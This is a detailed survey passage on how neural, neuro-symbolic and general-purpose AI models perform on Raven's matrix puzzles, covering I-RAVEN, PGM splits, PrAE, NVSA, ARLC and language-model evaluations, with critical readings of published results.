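Hu and colleagues kept RAVEN's matrices and replaced the candidates. Their version, Impartial-RAVEN or I-RAVEN, chooses three attribute changes in advance and applies them in every combination. If the correct panel is a large black triangle and the changes are to a square, to small and to white, the candidates are:

| | Large black | Large white | Small black | Small white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
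| **Triangle** | correct | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| **Square** | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Half the candidates are triangles, half are large and half are black. The same three kinds of change would produce the same set from any of the eight candidates, so counting attributes no longer helps. Without the matrix, accuracy fell to 12.2% for ResNet and 14.2% for CoPINet, about the same as guessing. CoPINet's accuracy with the matrix fell from 91.4% to 46.1%.

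Even on I-RAVEN, a solver can choose the right answer without finding all the rules. If it works out one of the three changed attributes, it can rule out four of the eight candidates. If it works out two, it has two candidates left and scores 50% by guessing between them. CoPINet's 46.1% therefore doesn't mean that it found all the rules in nearly half the puzzles.

Benny and colleagues repaired RAVEN differently. Their generator makes each new wrong candidate by changing one attribute of any existing candidate, right or wrong. A network shown only the candidates scored 17.2% on this version, slightly above chance. Networks also did somewhat better than chance on PGM without the matrix, scoring 22.4% in Barrett and colleagues' test and 18.6% in Benny and colleagues' test.

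The best recent scores do not depend on the shortcut. Song and Yuan's network solved 99.6% of the problems in I-RAVEN, a slightly higher share than in RAVEN.

### Puzzles unlike the training puzzles

Barrett and colleagues divided the PGM puzzles into training and test sets in eight ways, called splits. In seven of them, which they intended as the main test, every test puzzle contains something that the training puzzles left out. The table shows the percentage of puzzles WReN solved, first on new puzzles of the kind it trained on and then on the test puzzles. The last column shows Song and Yuan's test scores.

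| Split | What is new in the test puzzles | WReN, familiar kind | WReN, test | Song and Yuan, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing | 63.0 | 62.6 | 99.0 |
| Interpolation | Sizes and greys between the familiar ones | 79.0 | 64.4 | 87.3 |
| Pairs of triples | Two familiar triples that never occurred together | 63.9 | 41.9 | 45.5 |
| Attribute pairs | Rules on two attributes that never had rules together | 46.7 | 27.2 | 30.5 |
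| Triples | Seven of the 29 triples | 63.4 | 19.0 | 23.8 |
| Line type | Any rule on the type of line | 59.5 | 14.4 | 27.5 |
| Shape colour | Any rule on the colour of shapes | 59.1 | 12.5 | 13.3 |
| Extrapolation | Sizes and greys from the unused half of the range | 69.3 | 17.2 | 18.8 |

Between 2018 and 2025, the score rose by 36 points on the neutral split but by less than two on extrapolation. The 2020 network that scored 98% got 57.8% on interpolation and 14.9% on extrapolation, both lower than WReN's scores. Małkiński and Mańdziuk found that researchers had tested only nine of 32 methods on all eight splits, partly because training on such a large collection takes a long time.

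The failures may have different causes. In the extrapolation split, the rules are familiar, but Barrett and colleagues suggest that the network may fail to perceive sizes and shades outside its training range, which would be a failure of vision more than of reasoning. In the shape-colour split, the network sees coloured shapes during training, but their colour never matters and often varies at random. Training therefore rewards the network for ignoring shape colour, which it needs in the test.

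Barrett and colleagues argue that people differ from the network here, since anyone who can use XOR on line colours could almost certainly do the same with shapes. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They gave no human baseline because people come to such puzzles without the network's training. In informal trials, people with a lot of experience with the tests scored above 80%, while newcomers often failed to answer all the questions.

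Naming the rules during training helps a network with new combinations of familiar rules, but not with new rules. When Song and Yuan trained a basic version of their network with the correct triples as an extra signal, its score rose from 45.1% to 98.0% on pairs of triples and from 29.3% to 98.0% on attribute pairs. It still solved only 28.5% of the puzzles with unfamiliar triples, 14.0% of those with rules on shape colour and 13.0% of the extrapolation puzzles. The network had not learned a general idea of progression or XOR that it could apply to any attribute.

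### Withholding a whole rule

Li (2025), in *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices*, removed whole rules from the training puzzles. One training set, taken from I-RAVEN, had no progressions, and another had neither progressions nor arithmetic. Li then tested each model separately on puzzles with rules it had seen and puzzles with rules it had not.

Two of the three models, CoPINet and the Dual-Contrast Network, worked from pixels. The third was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, which Li trained from scratch on text. It received each figure as a list of numbers for its position, shape, size, colour and angle, and wrote out the missing panel in the same form. It therefore had the kind of description that people prepared for FAIRAVEN and BETTERAVEN. The table gives the average percentage solved over the seven layouts:

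| Model | One rule withheld: familiar rules | One rule withheld: new rule | Two rules withheld: familiar rules | Two rules withheld: new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, from text | 92.6 | 47.0 | 93.4 | 31.5 |
| CoPINet, from pixels | 58.5 | 30.3 | 72.8 | 16.1 |
| Dual-Contrast Network, from pixels | 56.9 | 36.4 | 77.4 | 23.9 |

Every model did much worse on rules it had not seen. The transformer was given perfect descriptions, so errors in reading the images cannot explain its drop, which is therefore stronger evidence of a reasoning problem than the results on PGM's extrapolation split. The lower scores with two rules withheld are harder to interpret, because those test puzzles also include arithmetic, which may be a harder rule.

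The transformer often got most of the panel right. With progression withheld, it predicted 96.9% of the individual items correctly in puzzles with a single central figure but chose the right candidate in only 45.3% of those puzzles. Li points out that the candidates often differ by only one or two items, so a single error can lead to the wrong choice. A partly correct panel can also be enough to find the right candidate, or to improve a guess, so the 47% average doesn't measure how often the model inferred the missing rule.

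Li concludes that the models rely more on memorised patterns than on abstract reasoning, but the results support only the narrower conclusion that these three models did not learn to infer a new rule from two example rows. A network trained on three or four rules can succeed by recognising each one, so the training does little to teach it to infer new rules. Some other systems build in explicit rules or learn rules about the attributes of objects.

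### Generating the missing panel

Nearly all the networks so far choose among candidates. Shi, Li and Xue (2025), in *Beyond Task-Specific Reasoning*, trained one to generate the missing panel and used the same network for four kinds of puzzle. It estimates how predictable a picture is from the others around it:

- In a matrix, the answer is the candidate that is most predictable from the eight given panels. A visual analogy, which has fewer panels, works in the same way.
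- In an odd-one-out puzzle, the answer is the picture that is least predictable from the rest.
- In a puzzle with two groups of pictures that follow different rules, a new picture belongs to the group from which it is more predictable.

The network divides each panel into patches and replaces each patch with the nearest entry in a learned "codebook", a fixed set of visual building blocks. It combines the patches into a small number of features, predicts the features of the missing panel, and generates that panel patch by patch. Shi and colleagues trained it on RAVEN and the neutral split of PGM, then tested it on the other kinds of puzzle without further training:

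| Puzzle | Solved (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEN matrices | 64.6 | 12.5 |
| PGM matrices | 38.1 | 12.5 |
| Odd one out, with RAVEN's figures and rules | 33.6 | 11.1 |
| Visual analogy, with RAVEN's figures and rules | 35.8 | 12.5 |
| Two groups, with RAVEN's figures and rules | 84.6 | 50.0 |
| Odd one out, with new figures and rules | 30.4 | 22.5 |
| Visual analogy, with new figures or rules | 28.8 | 25.0 |
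| Two groups, with new figures and rules | 52.8 | 50.0 |

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their network's RAVEN score is far below the 99% achieved by the best networks that choose among candidates. But their network predicts the answer without comparing the candidates, so it cannot use RAVEN's shortcut. It also beat five other answer-generating solvers, which scored 11.5% to 54.5% when trained without rule labels.

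The middle three rows are good evidence that what the network learned from matrices carries over to other kinds of puzzle, but the last three rows are not. Shi and colleagues interpret the scores of about 30% on the new odd-one-out puzzles and analogies as a degree of generalisation, but several simpler networks that did no better than guessing on RAVEN scored just as well on both. One of them solved 7.4% of RAVEN and 33.7% of the new odd-one-out puzzles. So the networks probably did not score above chance on these new tests by applying rules learned from matrices.

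### Completing a matrix like a damaged photograph

Hua and Kunda used an inpainting network, which had learned to fill in missing parts of photographs and had never trained on matrices. They chose it because people are not supposed to practise for Raven's test, and because it might work like Hunt's "Gestalt" procedure. Like ASTI, it is an object-free solver tested on scans of the printed booklets, but it learned its visual regularities from photographs.

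To solve a 2×2 problem, they joined the three given panels into one picture, trimmed the white space between them and marked the empty quarter as damaged. The network completed the picture, and they cut out the new quarter as its prediction. The network's encoder, F, which turns a picture into a set of features, then compared the prediction with each candidate:

distance = ‖ F(prediction) − F(candidate) ‖

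The candidate with the smallest distance was the answer. This is a predict-then-match solver, but it compares learned features where ASTI compares pixels.

The version trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects, solved 27 of the 36 CPM problems, which is average for nine-year-olds. It solved ten in Set A, ten in Set Ab and seven in Set B, which exactly matches the test norms for that total. The dissertation version of ASTI had solved 35.

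Versions trained on textures, scenes and faces solved 18, 17 and 11. Hua and Kunda conclude that performance depends on the images a network was trained on, and suggest that this may help explain why people's scores vary with their background. But the comparison favours the ImageNet version. They saved copies of that network throughout training and used the one with the highest CPM score, whereas the other three were already finished networks. They describe the ImageNet version's score of 27 as an optimistic estimate.

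On the SPM, all four versions performed at about chance in Sets C and D but surprisingly well in Set E, the hardest for people. On some Set E problems, the ImageNet version chose the right candidate even though it had generated a poor picture. Hua and Kunda suggest that this could be luck, or that the features capture something about the solution that the picture does not show. Another possibility is that a vague prediction tends to be closest to the most typical candidate, which might often be the right one. Running the solver with a blank or unrelated matrix would show how much of its score comes from the candidates alone.

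## Learning rules over the attributes of objects

Anything the transformer in Li's experiment learned about the rules was spread across the network's weights. Another group of models describes each panel by the attributes of its objects, such as shape, size, colour and number, then works out an explicit rule for each attribute and applies it to the last row.

Researchers often write that their models learn or induce rules, but they use these words for different processes. A program may choose from a list of finished rules that a person wrote, as the Structural Affinity method does. It may adjust the settings of a general template until the template expresses the rules in thousands of training puzzles. Or it may build a rule from the panels of a single puzzle, with no list to choose from. This last process is the closest to what a person must do when taking Raven's test without having seen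 a matrix before.

### A rule as an average of changes

Rasmussen and Eliasmith (2011), in *A Neural Model of Rule Generation in Inductive Reasoning*, tried to build rules from the puzzle itself. They started from Hunt's point that if people solve matrices with a ready-made library of rules, the test should measure acquired knowledge, much as a vocabulary test does. That would not fit the test's strong correlation with other reasoning tests.

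Their model represents everything as vectors, or lists of numbers. A person first describes each panel in words, and the model assigns a vector to every word. It then ties each attribute to its value by an operation called binding, and adds up the results:

panel = shape ⊗ circle + number ⊗ two + …

The symbol ⊗ stands for circular convolution, which combines two lists of n numbers, a and b, into a third list of the same length:

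cⱼ = Σ aₖ · bⱼ₋ₖ

The sum runs over k from 0 to n − 1, and positions past either end of the list wrap around to the other end.

A small example shows why this is useful. Suppose each list has eight entries, all 0 except for a single 1, whose position gives the number of objects. Counting positions from 0, "two" is 00100000. Circular convolution adds the positions, so binding "one" with "two" gives "three". Every list A also has an inverse, A′, and binding with A′ subtracts A's position. Binding the inverse of "one" with "two" puts the 1 in position 2 − 1 = 1, which represents the change "one more".

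For two neighbouring panels A and B, the change is A′ ⊗ B. The model averages this over all n neighbouring pairs in the rows:

T = (1/n) Σ A′ᵢ ⊗ Bᵢ

Suppose the first row of a matrix has one, two and three circles, the second has one, two and three squares, and the third has one and two triangles. In the toy version, each of the five neighbouring pairs of panels gives the same list, "one more", so their average is also "one more". Binding this average with the last given panel, two triangles, predicts three triangles.

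The real vectors are longer and have random entries, so the inverse is only approximate. Each change also contains leftovers that mix number with shape. Averaging the five pairs keeps the change they all share at full weight and reduces a leftover found in only one pair to a fifth of its weight. The rule therefore starts as something like "one more circle" and becomes "one more object". To show this, Rasmussen and Eliasmith applied the finished rule to four squares, which appear nowhere in the matrix, and the model picked five squares from the answers.

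That demonstration depends on how the number vectors relate to each other. If they were independent and random, the change from one to two would have nothing in common with the change from two to three, and neither would help to get from four to five. The model builds its own rule, but the numbers must already form a series in which each is the previous one bound with the same fixed vector. The 2011 paper describes the vocabulary as random and doesn't explain where this structure comes from.

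Rasmussen and Eliasmith ran the model on roughly 42,000 simulated nerve cells. The model also stores the rules it has built in a memory, which removes noise from a new rule if it resembles an old one. They answer Hunt by arguing that people may well have a library of rules, but have to work out a rule fairly well before they can recognise it. An ordinary program, separate from the simulated cells, decides when a rule is good enough and how to combine several rules.

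The 2011 paper gives no score on any version of Raven's test. It shows that accuracy rises with longer vectors and stricter standards for accepting a rule, and that repeated runs get different problems right, as people do. Rasmussen and Eliasmith (2014) extended the work to cognitive decline in *A spiking neural model applied to the study of human performance*, and describe that model as able to solve the APM.

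### Weighing a list of rules

Little and colleagues took the opposite approach, using a Bayesian model that weighs a fixed set of possible rules against each other. The Structural Affinity method adapted this model.

Suppose the first two rows of a matrix each show one, two and three dots, and the last row starts with two and three. Progression predicts four dots, addition predicts five, and distribution of three values predicts one. All three rules could have produced the complete rows, so the choice between them depends on their prior probabilities. If progression starts at 0.4, the other two start at 0.2 each, and no other rule fits, the final probabilities are 0.5 for progression and 0.25 for each of the others.

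If people choose in proportion to these probabilities, half will answer four, a quarter will answer five and a quarter will answer one. Unlike Lovett and Forbus's model, a model of this kind can therefore predict which wrong answers people will give. Little and colleagues fitted their model to both right and wrong answers on the SPM and APM, and used the results to propose several new mechanisms that may affect people's choices.

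The researchers present the model as a theory of what problem people are solving, not of the steps they take to solve it. A good fit would show that people's answers are consistent with weighing rules by their plausibility, but not where the rules come from, since the researchers supply both the rules and the features.

### From probabilities to an answer

PrAE, short for Probabilistic Abduction and Execution, also chooses from a fixed list, but it works from pixels. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Abstract Spatial-Temporal Reasoning via Probabilistic Abduction and Execution*, combined a neural network that recognises objects with a symbolic program that reasons about them. Researchers call such combinations neuro-symbolic. PrAE solves a puzzle as follows:

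1. A window slides over each panel. For each region, the network estimates the probability that it contains an object, and the probability of each shape, size and colour if it does.
2. The program combines these estimates into probabilities for the whole panel, such as the chance that it has three objects.
3. For each attribute, it calculates how probable each rule on its list is, given the eight panels. This step is the "abduction".
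4. It applies the most probable rule to the last row, which gives probabilities for the missing panel.
5. It chooses the candidate whose probabilities differ least from the prediction.

For step 3, the program lists every set of values for the eight panels that would satisfy a rule, then adds up their probabilities:

P(rule) ∝ Σ P(s₁) · P(s₂) · … · P(s₈)

Here s₁ to s₈ are the values in one such set.

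Zhang and colleagues use a matrix whose rows contain 1, 2 and 3 objects, then 1, 3 and 4, then 1, 2 and the gap. Suppose the network is certain about every panel except the first one in the last row. There it finds two possible objects, one with a probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.2. The chance of exactly one object is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

and the chance of two is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. PrAE assumes that no panel is empty, so it rescales these to about 0.80 and 0.20.

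Of the rules on the list, only addition fits both complete rows. Adding the two objects in the next panel gives three objects with a probability of 0.80 and four with 0.20. PrAE then looks for the candidate closest to that prediction, without having to settle on one number of objects for the uncertain panel.

Zhang and colleagues trained PrAE only on puzzles with up to four figures in a 2×2 grid, then tested it on all seven layouts. It solved 77.0% of I-RAVEN, while the best ordinary network with the same training solved 29.1% and CoPINet solved 22.8%. PrAE solved only 65.0% of the original RAVEN, probably because misreading a single attribute there can make any of the wrong candidates look right. In I-RAVEN, only three of the seven wrong candidates differ from the correct one by a single attribute.

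Because the parts are separate, we can see where errors arise. On I-RAVEN, the network read object sizes correctly only 67% of the time, but PrAE found the right rule for size in 88% of cases. Some errors don't hide the rule. For example, if the network reads every object as one size too large, a constant row still looks constant.

Errors in reading objects matter much more when each panel contains many of them. PrAE solved 90.5% of the puzzles with a single central figure but only 45.6% of those with a 3×3 grid. As a rough illustration, if a network reads each object correctly 95% of the time, it reads eight single-object panels without error 66% of the time. With nine objects in each panel, the figure falls to 2.5%.

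PrAE learns to recognise the attributes of objects, but Zhang and colleagues supplied the list of rules. They trained the network without labels for shapes or colours, though they did label the rule that governed each attribute in the training puzzles. They write that an ideal method would find the hidden rules by itself.

### Replacing the lists of cases with vectors

Listing every set of values that satisfies a rule takes a long time. A 3×3 grid has 511 possible arrangements of figures, and the rule "distribution of three values" can apply to them in more than 260 million ways. *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues, 2022) presents a system, NVSA, that avoids this listing by doing the calculations on vectors.

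For rules that involve arithmetic, NVSA writes the value v as a base vector, e, bound with itself v times. Binding then adds the values, as in the toy example above:

eᵛ ⊗ eʷ = eᵛ⁺ʷ

NVSA represents an uncertain value as a weighted sum, so the uncertain panel in the PrAE example would be 0.8·e¹ + 0.2·e². Binding it with e² gives 0.8·e³ + 0.2·e⁴, the same prediction as before, but one operation handles all the possibilities at once. To test for addition, NVSA binds the first two panels of each complete row and measures how similar the result is to the third.

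Given the true attributes as input, NVSA took 63 minutes on 2,000 puzzles with 3×3 grids and got 96.9% right. A version of PrAE with an unrestricted search took nearly 11 days and got 97.5% right. Working from pixels, NVSA solved 88.1% of I-RAVEN and 87.7% of RAVEN. The two scores are close because NVSA is a predict-then-match solver and cannot use RAVEN's shortcut.

As in PrAE, the rules are fixed and only the network that processes the pictures learns, again with labels for the true rules. It learns to turn a picture into a vector that matches entries in a dictionary of 6,600 possible objects, one for every combination of five shapes, six sizes, ten colours and 22 positions. In a separate test, the standard version could not recognise objects whose combination of attributes was missing from its training data. A different way of building the vectors raised accuracy on such objects to at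 most 72%.

### Fitting a template

*Probabilistic Abduction for Visual Abstract Reasoning via Learning Rules in Vector-symbolic Architectures* (Hersche, di Stefano and colleagues, 2024) introduced Learn-VRF, which replaces the handwritten rules with a template that a program fits to training puzzles. *Towards Learning Abductive Reasoning using VSA Distributed Representations* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2024) developed Learn-VRF into the Abductive Rule Learner with Context-awareness (ARLC).

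Because binding adds values, we can write ARLC's template in ordinary numbers:

third panel = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c₆) − (c₇ + c₈ + … + c₁₂)

Each of the twelve terms can be one of the first two panels in the row (x₁ and x₂), one of five panels from the other rows (o₁ to o₅), or zero. During training, each term is a weighted mixture of these eight options, and the weights are adjusted to bring the predicted third panels closer to the real ones. ARLC has five such rules, so it has 5 × 12 × 8 = 480 weights, compared with about 20,000 for Learn-VRF.

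The template can express all the rules that I-RAVEN applies to shape, size and colour:

| Rule | Third panel |
|---|---|
| Constant or progression | x₂ + x₂ − x₁ |
| Addition | x₁ + x₂ |
| Subtraction | x₁ − x₂ |
| Distribution of three values | o₁ + o₂ + o₃ − x₁ − x₂ |

In the last line, o₁ to o₃ are the panels of another complete row. If every row contains the same three values, subtracting the incomplete row's two known values from the complete row's total gives the missing value.

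To solve a new puzzle, ARLC applies all five rules to the first two rows and gives more weight to those that predict the third panels well. Camposampiero and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a matrix of colour values:

```
9  0  9
6  3  9
3  2  ?
```

The rule is addition, so the answer is 5. But both complete rows also add up to 18, so the formula for distribution of three values predicts them perfectly too, and it gives 13 for the missing value. ARLC has no basis for selecting one formula over the other.

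To solve this, Camposampiero and colleagues expanded Learn-VRF's template from six terms to twelve. The extra terms cancel only if the first column has the same total as a row, as it always does under distribution of three values. However, the first column of their own example also adds up to 18, so the extra terms cancel and the two rules remain tied. The solution would work if the last row began with 4 instead of 3, because the column would then add up to 19 and the longer formula would predict 8 for the complete rows instead of 9.

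ARLC learned its rules only from 2×2 grids and solved 92.4% of the I-RAVEN puzzles. A version whose weights the researchers set by hand scored the same, and further training raised that version's score only to 92.6%. ARLC therefore learned rules about as good as the ones the researchers wrote in the same template.

The table compares the neuro-symbolic systems on I-RAVEN, as percentages of puzzles solved:

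| System | Input | Rules | All layouts | Single figure | 3×3 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrAE | Pixels | Supplied | 77.0 | 90.5 | 45.6 |
| NVSA | Pixels | Supplied | 88.1 | 99.8 | 54.3 |
| Learn-VRF | True attributes | Fitted | 79.5 | 97.7 | 49.9 |
| ARLC | True attributes | Fitted | 92.4 | 98.4 | 80.0 |

Camposampiero and colleagues present ARLC's average as almost 5% better than NVSA's, but ARLC received the attributes from the files that generated the puzzles, while NVSA had to read them from pictures. When NVSA also had the true attributes, it solved 96.9% of the 3×3 grids with its supplied rules, while ARLC solved 80.0% with its learned rules.

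Most of ARLC's remaining errors involve rules about position. If one panel has figures in slots 1 and 2 and the next has them in slots 2 and 3, the addition rule puts figures in slots 1, 2 and 3 of the third. ARLC treats each arrangement as a single value, so it cannot combine two arrangements slot by slot. Camposampiero and colleagues say the model cannot learn such rules. ASTI, which does not represent objects, would find this rule by laying one panel over the other.

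Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address this gap with Rel-SAR, a system described in *Systematic Abductive Reasoning via Diverse Relation Representations in Vector-symbolic Architecture*. It adds vectors for true and false, which can record whether each slot contains a figure. Binding two "true" vectors gives "false", so binding works as XOR, and other combinations give AND and OR. Rel-SAR has one general formula for numerical rules and another for logical ones. For each puzzle, it searches for settings that give the same result in every row. For addition, the settings could produce the formula first + second − third, which is always 0. Sun and colleagues report a significant improvement in accuracy. People still supply the general formulas, but Rel-SAR can fit them using a single puzzle.

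### New combinations, new values and noisy input

These systems do best on puzzles that combine a familiar rule with an attribute it was never applied to during training. ARLC solved between 98.6% and 100% of such puzzles, depending on the combination. An ordinary network given the same kind of input solved between 14.8% and 75.0%.

This result follows largely from ARLC's design. It uses one set of rules for all attributes and encodes every attribute as a number, so if it learns addition from sizes, it can add colours too. The combination of rule and attribute is new only in that the training puzzles left it out. This built-in ability is still an advantage over networks like WReN, which had to learn each combination separately.

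New values are a harder test. Hersche, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Learning to Reason*, created a version of I-RAVEN with ten panels in each row and a much wider range of values, and expanded ARLC's template to 22 terms. They trained ARLC on a range of 50 values and tested it on up to 1,000. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved, and the percentage of values predicted correctly for attributes that follow addition or subtraction:

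| Puzzles | Fitted rules: solved | Fitted rules: arithmetic | Hand-set rules: solved | Hand-set rules: arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-RAVEN, one figure, up to 10 values | 98.4 | 99.9 | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| Ten panels per row, 50 values | 95.0 | 81.6 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Ten panels per row, 100 values | 95.0 | 78.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Ten panels per row, 1,000 values | 90.6 | 61.6 | 99.7 | 99.5 |

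ARLC didn't need retraining for the wider ranges, but its dictionary needed vectors for the new values. The hand-set rules stayed almost perfect, so the vectors can represent the larger sums. The weakness must lie in the fitted weights, which seem to approximate addition well enough for small numbers but not for large ones. The share of puzzles solved fell much less than arithmetic accuracy, partly because many attributes follow rules other than arithmetic and partly because a prediction with one wrong value can still be closer to the right answer than to any other candidate.

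ARLC received exact values in all of these tests, so they do not show how well it copes with unreliable perception. In principle it can handle uncertainty with weighted sums, as NVSA does. *I-RAVEN-X* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to simulate poor perception by adding up to ten irrelevant attributes and spreading the probability of each value, so that the correct one may have a probability of only 0.51. Its experiments cover only language models.

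The best evidence about noise comes from NVSA. On 3×3 grids, it solved 96.9% of puzzles when given the true attributes but only 54.3% from pixels. Both tests used the same rules, so errors in reading the pictures account for nearly all of the difference. Keeping probabilities instead of making firm decisions helps when a few readings are doubtful, but it isn't enough when there are many small objects.

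### What the puzzle generator already determines

PrAE, NVSA and ARLC use the same attributes and the same kinds of rule as RAVEN's generator. PrAE and NVSA also have the rules themselves built in, and NVSA's reasoning program is given the puzzle's layout. These systems don't have to discover what could vary in a puzzle, which is a large part of the difficulty for a person.

The conventional program that solved every RAVEN puzzle shows that a system has little reasoning left to do once it has the generator's own attributes and rules. PrAE and NVSA show that a network can recover those attributes from pictures fairly well, and ARLC shows that a program can recover most of the rules from examples.

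People come to the test already knowing about shapes, sizes and counting, so it is fair to give a solver some knowledge too. But people acquired theirs for other purposes, and it includes a great deal that the test never uses, whereas the knowledge in these systems fits the puzzle generator almost exactly. If a designer added a rule about the thickness of outlines, ARLC would have no attribute for thickness. If the new rule made a figure's colour depend on its size, ARLC would have no single rule that could express it.

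Rasmussen and Eliasmith's model is less tied to a particular set of puzzles because it does not start with a list of rules. Someone still has to describe the panels to it, and it can only learn rules that describe changes repeated from one panel to the next. Under Yang and Kunda's distinction between matching and induction, it is closer to induction than the neuro-symbolic systems are, but there is much less evidence that it works.

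The neuro-symbolic systems make their reasoning easier to inspect. A researcher can check which rule PrAE chose for each attribute, read ARLC's weights as formulas, or draw the panel that PrAE predicted. But this works only for pictures that the attributes can describe. Zhang and colleagues note that PrAE has difficulty with lower-level parts such as lines and corners. Panel C of the bar example is not one of the generator's five shapes, so PrAE would have to misclassify it as one of them before it could look for a rule.

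## General-purpose AI models on Raven's matrices

Unlike PrAE, NVSA and ARLC, which only solve matrices, general-purpose AI models are not designed for Raven's test. Companies train them on huge amounts of text, pictures or video. A language model reads and writes text. A vision-language model also accepts pictures, and a video model turns a picture and an instruction into a short video. Researchers can therefore present a matrix as a text description, as an image with the candidate answers, or as an image in which the model has to draw the missing panel.

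These models improve so fast that a score from 2025 is a poor guide to what they could do at the end of 2026.

### One puzzle in two forms

An invented puzzle shows the format that Camposampiero and colleagues use to present I-RAVEN as text:

```
row 1: (4,6,4), (3,6,4), (6,6,4)
row 2: (3,4,2), (6,4,2), (4,4,2)
row 3: (6,2,8), (4,2,8), ?
```

Each group of three numbers describes one figure. Here the first is the number of sides, the second is the size and the third is the shade. As a picture, the same puzzle looks roughly like this, with notes for what these symbols can't show:

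```
□  △  ⬡    large, mid-grey
△  ⬡  □    medium, pale grey
⬡  □  ?    small, dark grey
```

The shapes follow distribution of three values, while size and shade are constant in each row. The answer is (3,2,8), a small dark triangle.

To solve a matrix shown as a picture, a model has to find the figures, recognise a small triangle and a large one as the same shape, and work out which features might matter. A text version already provides this information, much as the handwritten descriptions did for FAIRAVEN, and leaves out everything irrelevant. If the picture includes the candidate answers, the model still has to interpret it but doesn't have to construct an answer. A model that has to draw the missing panel must do both.

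The psychologist Taylor Webb and colleagues used a similar translation, turning Raven's problems into matrices of digits, and found that language models consistently chose the right completion. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026), which uses their work as its running example, describes the digit version as "arguably" preserving the reasoning demands of the original. It treats the relation to human reasoning as a separate question, to be settled by comparing the model's answers with people's.

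### Longer rows and larger numbers

I-RAVEN-X, which Camposampiero and colleagues published in 2025, makes the text puzzles harder by using the same ten-panel rows and range of up to 1,000 values that ARLC was tested on. In a row that follows the addition rule, the last value is the sum of the other nine. Each panel contains a single figure.

They tested two ordinary language models, GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B, and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, which write out long workings before they answer. All four date from early 2025 or before. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved and, under "arithmetic", the percentage of values governed by addition or subtraction that the model got right:

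| Model | Queries per puzzle | I-RAVEN: solved | I-RAVEN: arithmetic | Ten panels, 1,000 values: solved | Ten panels, 1,000 values: arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 21 | 85.0 | 45.0 | 74.2 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 | 21 | 93.2 | 73.6 | 76.6 | 8.4 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 1 | 92.6 | 86.1 | 80.6 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1 | 80.6 | 74.8 | 82.8 | 65.8 |

The ordinary models needed 21 queries because the researchers asked about each of the three attributes seven times and took a majority vote.

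Camposampiero and colleagues emphasize accuracy on arithmetic, which fell on average from 80.5% to 63.0% for the reasoning models and from 59.3% to 4.4% for the ordinary ones. But the two kinds of model don't seem to have been given the same task. The reasoning models' prompts listed the eight candidates, half of which have the right value for any one attribute, so picking one at random gives the right value 50% of the time. The ordinary models apparently had to produce the value without a list, and a guess among 1,000 values is almost never right.

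The share of puzzles solved supports this reading. Size and shade each follow arithmetic in a quarter of the puzzles, and shape never does. Suppose a solver handles every other rule perfectly and chooses a candidate with the right arithmetic value with probability *a*. It should solve this share of the puzzles:

(3/4 + a/4)²

If a model only guesses at arithmetic, *a* is 0.5 and the formula gives 76.6%, exactly GPT-4's score on the longer puzzles. With the arithmetic scores of o3-mini and R1, the formula gives 81.0% and 83.6%, close to their actual scores of 80.6% and 82.8%. GPT-4 and the reasoning models therefore all seem to have handled the other rules almost perfectly. The reasoning models were better at long sums, but the fair comparison is roughly 63% against the 50% expected from guessing. If they guessed whenever they couldn't work out a sum, they worked out only about a quarter of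 the sums.

### Adding uncertainty

The language models also faced I-RAVEN-X's imitation of poor perception, with its irrelevant attributes and blurred values. A blurred 290, for example, might become "289 with probability 0.09, 290 with 0.75, 291 with 0.16". The table shows the percentage of ten-panel puzzles solved in early 2025 by the two reasoning models, with o3-mini at medium effort:

| Puzzle | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
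|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 81.0 | 82.8 |
| Ten irrelevant attributes | 69.8 | 77.0 |
| Blurred values, at the strongest setting | 75.6 | 63.0 |
| Both | 17.0 | 23.2 |

With both changes, the models scored little better than the 12.5% expected from guessing. Camposampiero and colleagues conclude that such models cannot consider several uncertain possibilities at once.

I don't think the test shows that. The true value always has a probability above 0.5, so it is the most likely of the three. A solver can recover the exact puzzle by keeping only the most likely value, without weighing possibilities as PrAE does. The models may have failed to find this simplification, or they may have lost track of the data, since with both changes the given panels alone contain 1,131 values, each with its own probability. Camposampiero and colleagues also mention the complexity of the prompt as a possible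 cause. A better test would sometimes make a wrong value the most likely one, as happens when a network misreads a picture.

### Matrices as images

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave pictures to ten vision-language models, most of them from 2025. They took 20 puzzles from each of RAVEN's seven layouts and put the matrix and its eight candidates into one image. Averaged over the layouts, the models solved:

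| Model | Solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 |
| GLM 4.6V | 36 |
| GPT-5 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 |
| o4-mini | 21 |
| GLM 4.5V | 13 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 10 |

Haznitrama and colleagues give the human average as 81.4% and attribute it to RAVEN's creators, who reported 84.4%. By either figure, people did far better than the models. The puzzles came from the original version of RAVEN, but the models evidently didn't use the flaw in its candidate answers.

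On the multiple-choice text puzzles, by contrast, GPT-5 outscored people, solving 54% while nine human volunteers averaged 43%. Haznitrama and colleagues infer that the difficulty with images comes from the models rather than the task. However, the text puzzles were grids of character strings with rules about things like the number of vowels or the order of the letters, not translations of the pictures. People may have struggled because those rules are strange, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pictures.

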